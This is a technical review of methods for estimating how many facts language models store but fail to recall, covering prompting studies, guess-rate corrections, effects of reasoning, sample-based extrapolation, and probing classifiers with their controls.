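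The encoding tasks run only in the forward direction, so the forward questions are the fairer comparison. GPT-5 gets both forward questions right for 82.9% of the encoded facts, so it misses at most about 17% on either question alone, roughly half the headline figure. Even this 17% could partly come from the definitions. A model with a 91% chance of success at each forward task, with or without context, would get both questions right 83% of the time and at least one of two right 99% of the time.

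Calderon and colleagues' results barely depend on how many responses they sampled, so the gap isn't due to random variation between responses. When they required at least 99% of the responses to a task to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking still recovered more than 10% of them.

They also ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of wording, and none were significant. But these tests compare overall success rates. Two wordings can each succeed on 90% of facts and fail on a different 10%, so requiring both to succeed would still lower the score.

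One wrong answer out of four counts as a failure of recall, even if the question was faulty. To check for faulty questions, Calderon and colleagues manually reviewed 237 facts for which the four strongest models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found only three errors, so faulty questions probably account for little of the gap.

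A better test would compare the question in context with the forward question in the article's wording. Both questions ask for the same thing in nearly the same words, and each is a single task, so a difference in results would show what the context adds.

### Whether the context gives the answer away

The context may help a model guess a fact as well as remember it. One of the instructions for selecting facts gives an example text which says that the Panathenaic Stadium is in Athens and that, after being refurbished, it hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the ___. The answer is "first modern Olympics". The instructions call this a suitable test because it requires specific knowledge, but someone who had never heard of the stadium might well guess the answer.

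To limit such guesses, Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen out candidates whose answers followed from common sense or from hints in the text. For example, it was told to reject "Iran" as the answer to a sentence about the Strait of Hormuz that gives the strait's name in Persian. The screening kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidates, from which they drew a smaller, balanced set. Some guessable facts probably remain, because the screening relies on a model's classifications.

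The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gives a rough idea of how many answers can be guessed from the context. Given the same context, it succeeds for only 14.3% of the facts, including any that it stores, so a weak model can't guess most of the answers. A stronger model is better at using hints, so its guess rate may be much higher.

Even a high guess rate would not change the encoding result much, though. The corrected score from earlier, $(A-g)/(1-g)$, is a lower bound on the share of facts stored. With GPT-5's 95.3% and a guess rate of 50%, it is

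$$\frac{0.953-0.5}{1-0.5}\approx 91\%.$$

If GPT-5 stored only 80% of the facts, it would have had to guess more than three quarters of the rest correctly. That seems unlikely when many answers are names, dates or numbers. Using articles about events after a model's training would test this directly, because the model couldn't have stored those facts.

The claim that these models store most of the facts in WikiProfile is well supported, but the set is favourable. The facts come from Wikipedia, which the models almost certainly saw in training, and Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded.

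The result also shows little about how a model stores a fact. A model may be able to continue a familiar paragraph but not use the same information elsewhere, which would fit Elhelo and colleagues' finding about facts learned for a single task. Some facts may be stored in a form that the model can recall only in one direction or in one kind of text, whereas "lost keys" suggests one stored fact that needs a better cue.

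### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues argue that rare facts are mainly hard to recall, not missing. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of five points. Among the encoded facts, it recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

The two standards would produce a similar pattern on their own. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of success at any task about a popular fact and 89% at any task about a rare one, again independently:

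| Standard | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single task | 96% | 89% | 7 points |
| Either of two tasks | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1 point |
| All four tasks | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

The seven-point difference mostly disappears under the "either" standard and triples under the "all four" standard. The larger gap in recall is therefore weak evidence that rarity affects recall more than storage.

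Calderon and colleagues also asked all the questions in multiple-choice form, with four options. In this form, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They infer that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

But multiple-choice options let a model answer a reverse question with a forward association. If the question is which band Bobby Paterson formed and "Love and Money" is an option, the model can get from the band's name to its bassist without being able to get from Paterson to the band. The multiple-choice result shows that the model can use what it stores to recognise the answer, but not that it stores a link from the bassist to the band.

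### What thinking adds

Thinking provides better evidence of latent knowledge because the questions and the standard stay the same. Calderon and colleagues consider three ways it could raise the score. It could make answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, such as guessing that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk because the Boardwalk was a well-known club in Manchester, the band's home city. Or it could help the model recall the answer itself.

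When models trained to think did so, they got at least one of their eight responses right more often and also became more consistent. Added variety alone would explain the first improvement but not the second. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, also got at least one response right more often but became less consistent, so variety seems the better explanation for them.

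Consistent answers don't rule out inference, since a model can make the same educated guess every time. GPT-2 XL gave consistent answers even about people who don't exist. More useful evidence is that thinking recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model can't otherwise recall, but fewer than 20% of the facts it fails to encode.

We can treat the success rate on unencoded facts as a rough estimate of how often the model guesses correctly. For GPT-5, thinking recovers about 17% of the unencoded facts and 64% of the encoded ones. Correcting the 64% for guessing gives $(0.64-0.17)/(1-0.17)\approx 57\%$, so most of the recovery would be recall. This may overstate recall, because GPT-5 couldn't supply the unencoded facts even when given the Wikipedia text, so they are probably harder to guess than the encoded ones. The guess rate is also uncertain because it comes from only about a hundred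 facts.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps models recall facts. They tested three models that can run with reasoning on or off, so the weights were the same in both cases. They asked 1,000 questions from each of two sets: SimpleQA-Verified, which has difficult questions of many kinds, and EntityQuestions, which has simple questions built from templates. They mainly measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for $k$ up to 100. Reasoning increased pass@k for all three models and nearly doubled it in one case.

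Pass@k rewards varied guessing, as the any-prompt score for early models does. The reasoning passages often list candidate answers, which could easily make the guesses more varied. Gekhman and colleagues limited this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing four relations with many possible answers.

Their controls are more informative. In one, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." and repeated it until it was as long as the original passage. These are the percentages of single answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right:

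| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The filler, "Let me think." repeated, contains no facts that could serve as clues to the answer, yet it accounts for at least about three quarters of the gain. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the model benefits from the extra computation and not just from being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

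The filler can't teach the model the answer, because it contains nothing about the subject or about typical answers. We can't fully rule out that it helps the model guess better, though. In one example, the model says Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but with the filler it gives the correct year, 2018. The extra computation may have helped the model retrieve the date, or it may have only changed which of two plausible years the model guessed.

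The filler did not match real reasoning at larger values of $k$, so the content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context. Even with reasoning off, the model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal at first, but succeeded when given its own list of the other nine. The list rules out nine wrong answers, but the model still has to produce the name Birendra from its weights.

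On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly after 41.4% of the reasoning passages that contained only true statements, but after only 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. Hard questions could cause both false statements and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared passages about the same question.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reason better about facts by rewarding it for correct answers to TriviaQA quiz questions. Its score on held-out TriviaQA questions rose from 36.5% to 63.6% when answers had to match the key exactly, but only from 60.1% to 70.0% when a second model first extracted the answer from the reply. Much of the larger gain therefore came from learning the expected format.

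The remaining ten points could come from better recall or better guessing. Ma and Hewitt noticed that the trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer and didn't seem much better, and that the model sometimes appeared to "just guess more accurately". On SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder, the score rose by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This could be because the training mostly improved guesses about common trivia, or because the model had stored few of the SimpleQA answers.

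### Examples in place of a question

Another way to test for stored facts is to leave out the question. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, give the model only a list of subjects and objects, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and let it continue. The model has to infer from the examples that the numbers are birth years. They use 50 examples for each relation.

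Four open-weight models tested on 12 relations got an average of 61% of the facts right with this method, compared with 45% with hand-written prompts and 32% with prompts mined from Wikipedia. Some of the advantage comes from showing the models what form the answer should take. When the models only had to rank 100 possible answers, they scored 78% with this method and 71% with hand-written prompts, which reduced the lead from 16 points to seven.

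A few examples before an ordinary question mainly show the type of answer expected. Llama 2 7B gave the physicist Peter Grünberg's birth year correctly even after examples with false years or unknown people. Without a question, the examples also have to convey the relation, in this case birth year. Given only examples, the model correctly answered 1939 when all four years were right, but answered 2007 when three of the four were false.

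Wu and colleagues' design contains no wording to tune, which they say eliminates the risk of hints. But its 50 correct examples also show the model which answers are common. The multiple-choice score for an athlete's position rose from 17% with hand-written prompts to 43% with examples. BERT's score on this kind of relation rose when a prompt favoured "midfielder", and a list of 50 athletes and their positions could have a similar effect.

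A person's name reveals little about their exact birth year, so a correct year is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. When the team added invented people to the list, Mistral-7B gave their invented birth years probabilities close to zero. For a relation such as native language, even an invented name could suggest the right answer.

The smallest model in the study shows how much guessing there might be overall. Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights, chose the right answer out of 100 for 33.4% of the facts across 50 relations. Picking at random would give 1%. The model may store some facts, but it is smaller than BERT-base, and it seems likely that many of its correct answers came from names and common answers. If it stored none of the facts, and if Llama 2 70B guessed equally well, the larger model's corrected score would be

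$$\frac{0.846-0.334}{1-0.334}\approx 77\%$$

instead of 84.6%. This is only a rough figure, because the smaller model probably stores something and the larger one probably guesses better. A fairer correction would also treat each relation separately.

### One correct answer in fifty

Some studies count a fact as latent if the model produces it at least once in many attempts. How far we can trust this depends mostly on how many answers are plausible. If a model picks at random from $m$ answers, its chance of being right at least once in 50 attempts is

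$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{50}.$$

| Number of plausible answers | Chance of at least one correct guess in 50 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 99.96% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 39,354 | 0.13% |

For continents, the criterion would count almost every fact as stored even if the model stored none of them. The last row is the number of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological concepts that gives each term its own code, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion".

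In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the codes for terms in two catalogues, the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists medical signs and symptoms. The model's most probable answer was correct for only 2.8% of 800 terms from the phenotype catalogue. The researchers then sampled 50 answers per term and counted the code as latent knowledge if any answer was correct.

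Researchers tested a model on 400 Gene Ontology terms they had set aside. Its most probable answer was the correct code for 21 of them, or 5%. For about 40 more, the correct code appeared at least once in 50 samples, which raises the share credited to the model to about 15%. Choosing at random among all the codes would add less than one term.

The model's guesses are unlikely to be random, though. If it often gives the same few dozen well-known codes regardless of the term, it will be right whenever one of those codes happens to match the term. The sample deliberately included common terms, so this could explain some of the 40. A tester could check by counting how often the model gives the same codes for the wrong terms.

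Training the model provided some independent support. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned it on 400 other Gene Ontology terms and tested it on the held-out terms after each of 20 rounds. Of the 379 held-out terms it got wrong at first, it got 22 right at some point. Terms without latent knowledge hardly ever became correct. After adjustment for how common the terms and codes were, the rate of becoming correct was about 14 times as high for terms with latent knowledge, with a wide uncertainty range of 4 to 43 times.

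Unlike native languages and continents, codes are nearly arbitrary, so learning the codes of other terms shouldn't reveal much about those of held-out terms. The gains on held-out terms are therefore plausibly elicitation, with training strengthening associations that were too weak to produce the top answer. But a term counted as correct if the model got it right after any one of the 20 rounds, and training also caused losses. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms the model originally got right, including some from the training set, it later got 24 wrong at least once. Some of the apparent gains may just be weak associations that produce the top answer in some rounds and not others.

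### Extrapolating to answers nobody has seen

All the methods so far count answers that a model gives. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) present KnowSum, a method that tries to estimate how many more correct answers a model would give if someone kept asking. For example, they asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted how often each theorem appeared.

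The method comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they saw only once or twice to estimate how many they missed. If many theorems appear only once in 600,000 answers, there are probably many others that narrowly failed to appear.

Suppose a theorem appears $\lambda$ times on average in the original answers, following a Poisson distribution. The chance that it is missing from them but turns up in $t$ times as many further answers is

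$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)=\sum_{s\ge1}-(-t)^s\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^s}{s!}.$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that the theorem appears exactly $s$ times in the original answers. Adding up over all theorems, and writing $n_s$ for the number seen exactly $s$ times, gives the Good–Turing estimate of new theorems:

$$t\,n_1-t^2n_2+t^3n_3-\cdots$$

The estimate is stable enough to be useful when $t$ is 1. Li and colleagues set $t$ to 100, which gives $n_2$ a weight of 10,000, so small random variations in the counts would overwhelm the result. They therefore use a smoothed version that keeps only the first $k$ terms and shrinks their weights. With $k=6$, each theorem seen once adds about 5.8 to the estimate, each one seen twice subtracts about 14.3, and each one seen three times adds about 19.

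| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

The estimate puts ChatGPT-4o ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, even though ChatGPT-3.5 had named more theorems. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method corrects misleading counts. But it also gives Mistral-7B, a small model, almost six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude surely stores more than 201 theorems and probably just repeats the well-known ones when asked for a list. The estimate is of what a particular prompt would produce, so it changes with the prompt and the random sampling settings.

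The team tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they only extended to one, two or three times as many answers as the method was given, which is little evidence for extrapolating to 100 times as many. The estimates also level off at around $t=80$, which Li and colleagues give as a reason for stopping at 100. The formula would produce this plateau regardless of what a model stored, because for a fixed $k$ the weights approach constants as $t$ grows (6, −15, 20 and so on for $k=6$).

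KnowSum's estimate can therefore be too high or too low. It is too low if the model stores theorems it would never name in response to the prompt. It may be too high if some of the rare correct names are lucky guesses. A model that combines mathematicians' names with the word "theorem" will sometimes name a real theorem by chance. With $k=6$, a correct name that appears once adds itself and nearly six unseen theorems to the total.

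Li and colleagues also asked the models to invent a dream job for themselves, a task with no correct answers to store. For most models, the jobs they named made up about 23% of the estimated total, and Li and colleagues interpret the rest as internal knowledge the models had not expressed. Here the method can only measure how varied a model's answers would become, and the theorem counts also depend on this variety.

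## Scores from classifiers trained on a model's activations

Researchers can also look at a model's activations rather than its answers. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes a text. Researchers record them for many texts with known labels and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well on new texts, the model seems to contain the information, whether or not it states it.

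Like a tuned prompt, the classifier learns from labelled examples, so some of its score may come from those examples. Researchers who study grammar in language models argued about this problem before anyone raised it for facts.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. High accuracy could mean that the activations encode parts of speech. But the activations also encode the word itself, so a powerful classifier could instead learn from its training examples that "cat" is a noun.

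To find out how much a classifier can learn by itself, they trained the same kind of classifier on a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for all the word's occurrences. Nothing in ELMo corresponds to these tags, so the classifier has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

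| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a classifier combine activations in more complicated ways than the weighted sum a linear classifier uses. A classifier with a large hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than a linear one on parts of speech and more than 21 points higher on random tags. Hewitt and Liang therefore prefer selective classifiers, which score well on the real task but poorly on random tags, and urge caution about results from less selective ones.

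Selectivity can also change conclusions about a model. A linear classifier is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The classifier may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

### The case for the strongest classifier

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this advice. They argued that researchers should use the most accurate classifier they can find, however complex it is. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations $R$ reduce our uncertainty about the label $T$:

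$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, because that would take the true probability $p$ of each label given the activations. A classifier supplies estimated probabilities $q$ instead. Its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct label, is the true remaining uncertainty plus an error:

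$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

KL divergence is never negative, so

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

A better classifier has a smaller error, so it gives a tighter lower bound. This is a more careful version of the argument that the best prompt gives the best lower bound on stored facts. It also removes the credit for common answers, because a classifier that only reproduces the overall label frequencies has a cross-entropy of $H(T)$, so the bound is zero.

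For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, $H(T)$, was 3.61 bits, and the best classifier trained on activations from a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. By this estimate, the activations contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a classifier learning the task and finding the information in the activations, because whatever it used to predict the tag must have been there. They also object to penalising memorisation, since people have to memorise words to learn a language.

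They then prove that finding information about parts of speech in BERT's activations with their measure reveals nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so a sentence can in principle be reconstructed from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

To get a more useful figure, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT was ahead in five of 11 languages and slightly behind in the other six. It should never be behind on the true quantities, so even the best of 50 trained classifiers could leave a loose bound.

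### Information in the activations and facts in the weights

Both teams are right, but about different quantities. Pimentel and colleagues measure what an ideal classifier could work out from the activations. Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of the processing the language model has already done, so that a simple classifier can do the rest. Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make information easier to extract and recommend that researchers find a rigorous way to measure this.

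Each argument also relies on an assumption that is problematic for facts. Using the control task means assuming that a classifier's ability to memorise random labels indicates how much it could learn about the real task. But random labels contain no patterns, so the control can't detect when a classifier learns a real pattern, such as the link between "football" and FIFA.

The mutual-information argument assumes that we want to measure the information in the activations. Suppose a classifier had memorised the birthplace of every person in Wikidata. It could then give Conti's birthplace from the activations of any network that preserves his name, even one with random weights. The activations would contain enough information to identify the answer, but the fact would be stored in the classifier. A high bound on mutual information therefore doesn't show that the language model stores anything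 about Conti.

As with tuned prompts, testing a classifier on held-out facts prevents it from scoring well by memorising the answers, but it can still learn regularities from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues had this debate in mind when they tuned prompts on damaged copies of BERT. They likened their copy with random weights to the controls used by Pimentel and colleagues, and their copy with random embeddings to those used by Hewitt and Liang.

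### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used a classifier to look for facts that a model's output probabilities don't reveal. They define knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. If the scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number, the degree of knowledge is

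$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. So $K$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. (This $K$ describes one question, unlike the $K$ for the share of facts stored.) The full definition averages over all wordings of the question, but the team used one wording to save computation. They call a fact perfectly known when $K=1$.

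This definition gives partial credit for near misses. For Conti's birthplace, BERT-large ranked the correct answer, Florence, a close second to Rome, so it would get most of the credit instead of none.

External scoring methods may use only the model's output probabilities. The team tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), the tester shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability that the model picks "correct". The internal method is a linear classifier applied to the model's activations for the question and answer together. The team counts a significantly higher average $K$ for the internal method as evidence of hidden knowledge.

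One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
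| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three and "Volvo" above two. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", but a tie earns no credit. The classifier ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so by its ranking the model knows the fact perfectly. This is possible even though the classifier gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores.

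### The gap and the answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, covering four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model being tested, and a separate model marked each answer right or wrong.

The classifier had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead over the best external method was 40%, but the lead differed greatly between models, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method every time, so models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

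For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the candidates, and in 9% of all questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the true answer a probability below 1%. The researchers conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and still almost never produce it.

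Chance can't explain much of this. The team's labelled data for the spouse questions average more than 200 candidate answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the true answer first. But a classifier can do better than chance without relying on stored facts.

### What the classifier could learn from its examples

The classifier was trained on 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, with one correct and one wrong answer per question. The external methods had no training, so some of the classifier's lead could come from what it learned from those examples rather than from what the language model already knew.

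To reduce this risk, the team chose relations with many possible answers and rejected others, such as occupation and capital city, because a model could guess common answers. They deleted questions that contained the full true answer, which would rule out a question about the "Fiat Multipla" with the answer "Fiat". No test question appeared in the training set. For spouses, they also made sure that nobody was the subject of a question in one set and the answer to a question in the other.

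The classifier was trained almost entirely on questions that the model seemed able to answer. Otherwise it might have learned to recognise which questions the model can answer instead of which answers are right.

Manufacturer is still a questionable relation to test, because a product's name often reveals its manufacturer, as it does in LAMA. The filter can miss such clues. It keeps the Volvo question because the recorded answer is "Volvo Buses", and "Volvo B58" doesn't contain that whole phrase. If the classifier has learned to prefer companies that share a word with the product, it will rank both Volvo answers above BMW without any information about the bus, so the example doesn't show that Gemma stores the fact.

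Product names can't explain the whole gap, since the classifier also scored higher on spouses, record labels and authors. A person's Korean-sounding name might help it favour a spouse with a Korean-sounding name, but that would rarely be enough to pick the right person out of 200 candidates.

The classifier could also use the form of the answers as a clue. The correct training answers were the model's top choices and matched the database's wording exactly. The wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. If the wrong answers were more often odd or badly formed, the classifier could learn to score tidy names higher. That would also raise the scores of the true answers added to the test by hand, because they came from the same kind of database. However, using the model's own wrong answers makes the training harder than using invented ones, which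 might be implausible to the model for other reasons.

A simple control would be to give the classifier the answers without the questions. Gekhman and colleagues don't report one, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a similar check on logic problems. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to separate valid conclusions from altered ones. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, was 0.962 with the premises in the model's input and still 0.817 without them, where guessing gives 0.5. Much of the classifier's success therefore came from how plausible the conclusions were on their own, which doesn't depend on whether they followed from the premises.

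Visible features of the text predicted correctness even better when the models wrote their own conclusions. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten such features, including length and format, had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the activations.

Villuri and colleagues removed this shortcut in another task, which asked where an ant ends up after a series of moves. Every wrong answer was the correct answer to another problem, so the answers alone did not reveal which were correct, and a classifier that saw only them scored exactly 0.500. A similar design could work for facts. If the wrong candidates for each book had written other books in the test, the form of their names would no longer distinguish them from the right candidate.

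### True answers added by hand

The team had to add the true answer by hand for 64% of the questions. Without it, most of these would have had no correct candidate to rank, and every method would have received a $K$ of 0. But an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples must have a very low generation probability, so ranking by that probability will almost always put it near the bottom, while the classifier can still rank it highly.

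Gekhman and colleagues compared results with and without the added answers. Adding them never increased the number of perfectly known facts when answers were ranked by generation probability, and often reduced it. When the classifier ranked the answers, the number increased considerably for every model and relation. We would expect this increase if the classifier reads stored facts and the model has hidden knowledge, but also if the classifier partly recognises the form of a database entry.

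They also used each method to choose one answer per question, which shows how much depends on the additions:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2 |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3 |
| Classifier's top choice among the sampled answers | 23.7 |
| Classifier's top choice, with the true answer added | 32.0 |

When choosing among answers that the models gave, the classifier beat generation probability by only 1.4 points. It gained another 8.3 points only when someone supplied the true answer. The classifier also missed many correct answers that the models produced, since choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have scored 44.3%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were lucky guesses, which would explain why the classifier didn't recognise them.

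### How much the output already reveals

The team's definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, but the team could test only three external methods. A better way to use the output probabilities might narrow the gap.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output. Their smallest model answered "YES" to all 1,200 logic problems and so scored 50%. But its preference for "YES" over "NO" was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the classifier. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "YES" raised the model's accuracy to 81%. For a model with 8 billion weights, the classifier's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the output's.

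This doesn't refute the 40% gap, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. P(True) also uses the output in much the way Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the classifier still beat it. Villuri and colleagues tested reasoning on synthetic problems, so the gap may well be larger for facts.

They also found, perhaps more importantly, that larger models sometimes attached letters to the wrong verdicts when a prompt asked for an arbitrary letter instead of "YES" or "NO". With one such prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) prompt also asks for a letter, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Their models can't have reversed the letters consistently, because P(True) was the best external method, but occasional confusion would have lowered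 its score. Repeating the test with words instead of letters would show whether this happened.

### Facts from after training

A more direct control is to test a classifier on facts that the model can't have stored. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. They compared multiple-choice questions based on the training data with questions about events after March 2025, when the models were already finished. Their score is the average probability, in percent, that a linear classifier gives to correct answers. Each range covers two sets of questions.

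| Model size | Facts from the training data | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 80–83 | 61–64 |
| 13 billion | 76–83 | 51–60 |
| 32 billion | 71–78 | 51 |

The higher scores on training facts suggest that the classifier responds to something the model learned. But the smallest model's classifier also gives correct answers an average score above 60% for facts the model has never seen, so we should compare its 80% on training facts with that figure, not with zero.

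Ye and colleagues report a classifier score of 84% for how well models encode rare facts, but find that the models express only 54% of those facts. They interpret the difference as a failure of recall. However, the 84% is an average probability and the 54% is a share of correct answers, so subtracting them doesn't give the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled.

The scores on later events may also be too low to serve as a guess rate. To avoid facts that had reached the models early, the team kept only questions that all three models got wrong on each of 11 attempts, which also removed questions that were easy to guess. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's classifier scored 70% on one of the two sets of later events, close to the 75% it scored on one of the two sets of training facts.

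### Another model's activations

If a classifier detects something stored in one particular model, it should do worse on another model's activations. Researchers have tested this on a related task, in which the classifier is given only the question and predicts whether the model will answer it correctly.

In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained such classifiers on trivia questions and found that they also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. The classifiers predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. The team concluded that the classifiers had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. The classifiers may still have learned which questions are easy, since most models do better on questions about famous people than on questions about obscure ones.

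Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this possibility by training classifiers to predict one model's success from another model's activations. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions. On the full test sets, another model's activations generally worked as well as the model's own. The one exception was Gemma, whose own activations worked slightly better on factual questions.

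The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so an activation pattern that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues trained the classifiers on all questions but tested them separately on those where one model was right and the other wrong. In this test, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The advantage was close to zero in the earliest layers and grew in later layers, which is consistent with the model gradually retrieving a fact as it processes the question.

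With a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, among the outside sources, the advantage on factual questions was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC, or 3–7% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. The advantage was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

This is good evidence that the activations contain something specific to each model, but the 5% gap is hard to interpret. On the selected questions, one model succeeds exactly when the other fails. If the outside model's activations show that it knows the answer, the classifier will wrongly predict that the tested model knows it too. This widens the gap even if the tested model's activations contain nothing specific to it.

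Equal performance on the full test sets also does not show that models lack stored facts. If Llama and Gemma both store Dante's birthplace, a classifier trained on either model's activations may predict that the other will answer correctly. Another language model is therefore not a strict control, because it can store the facts too.

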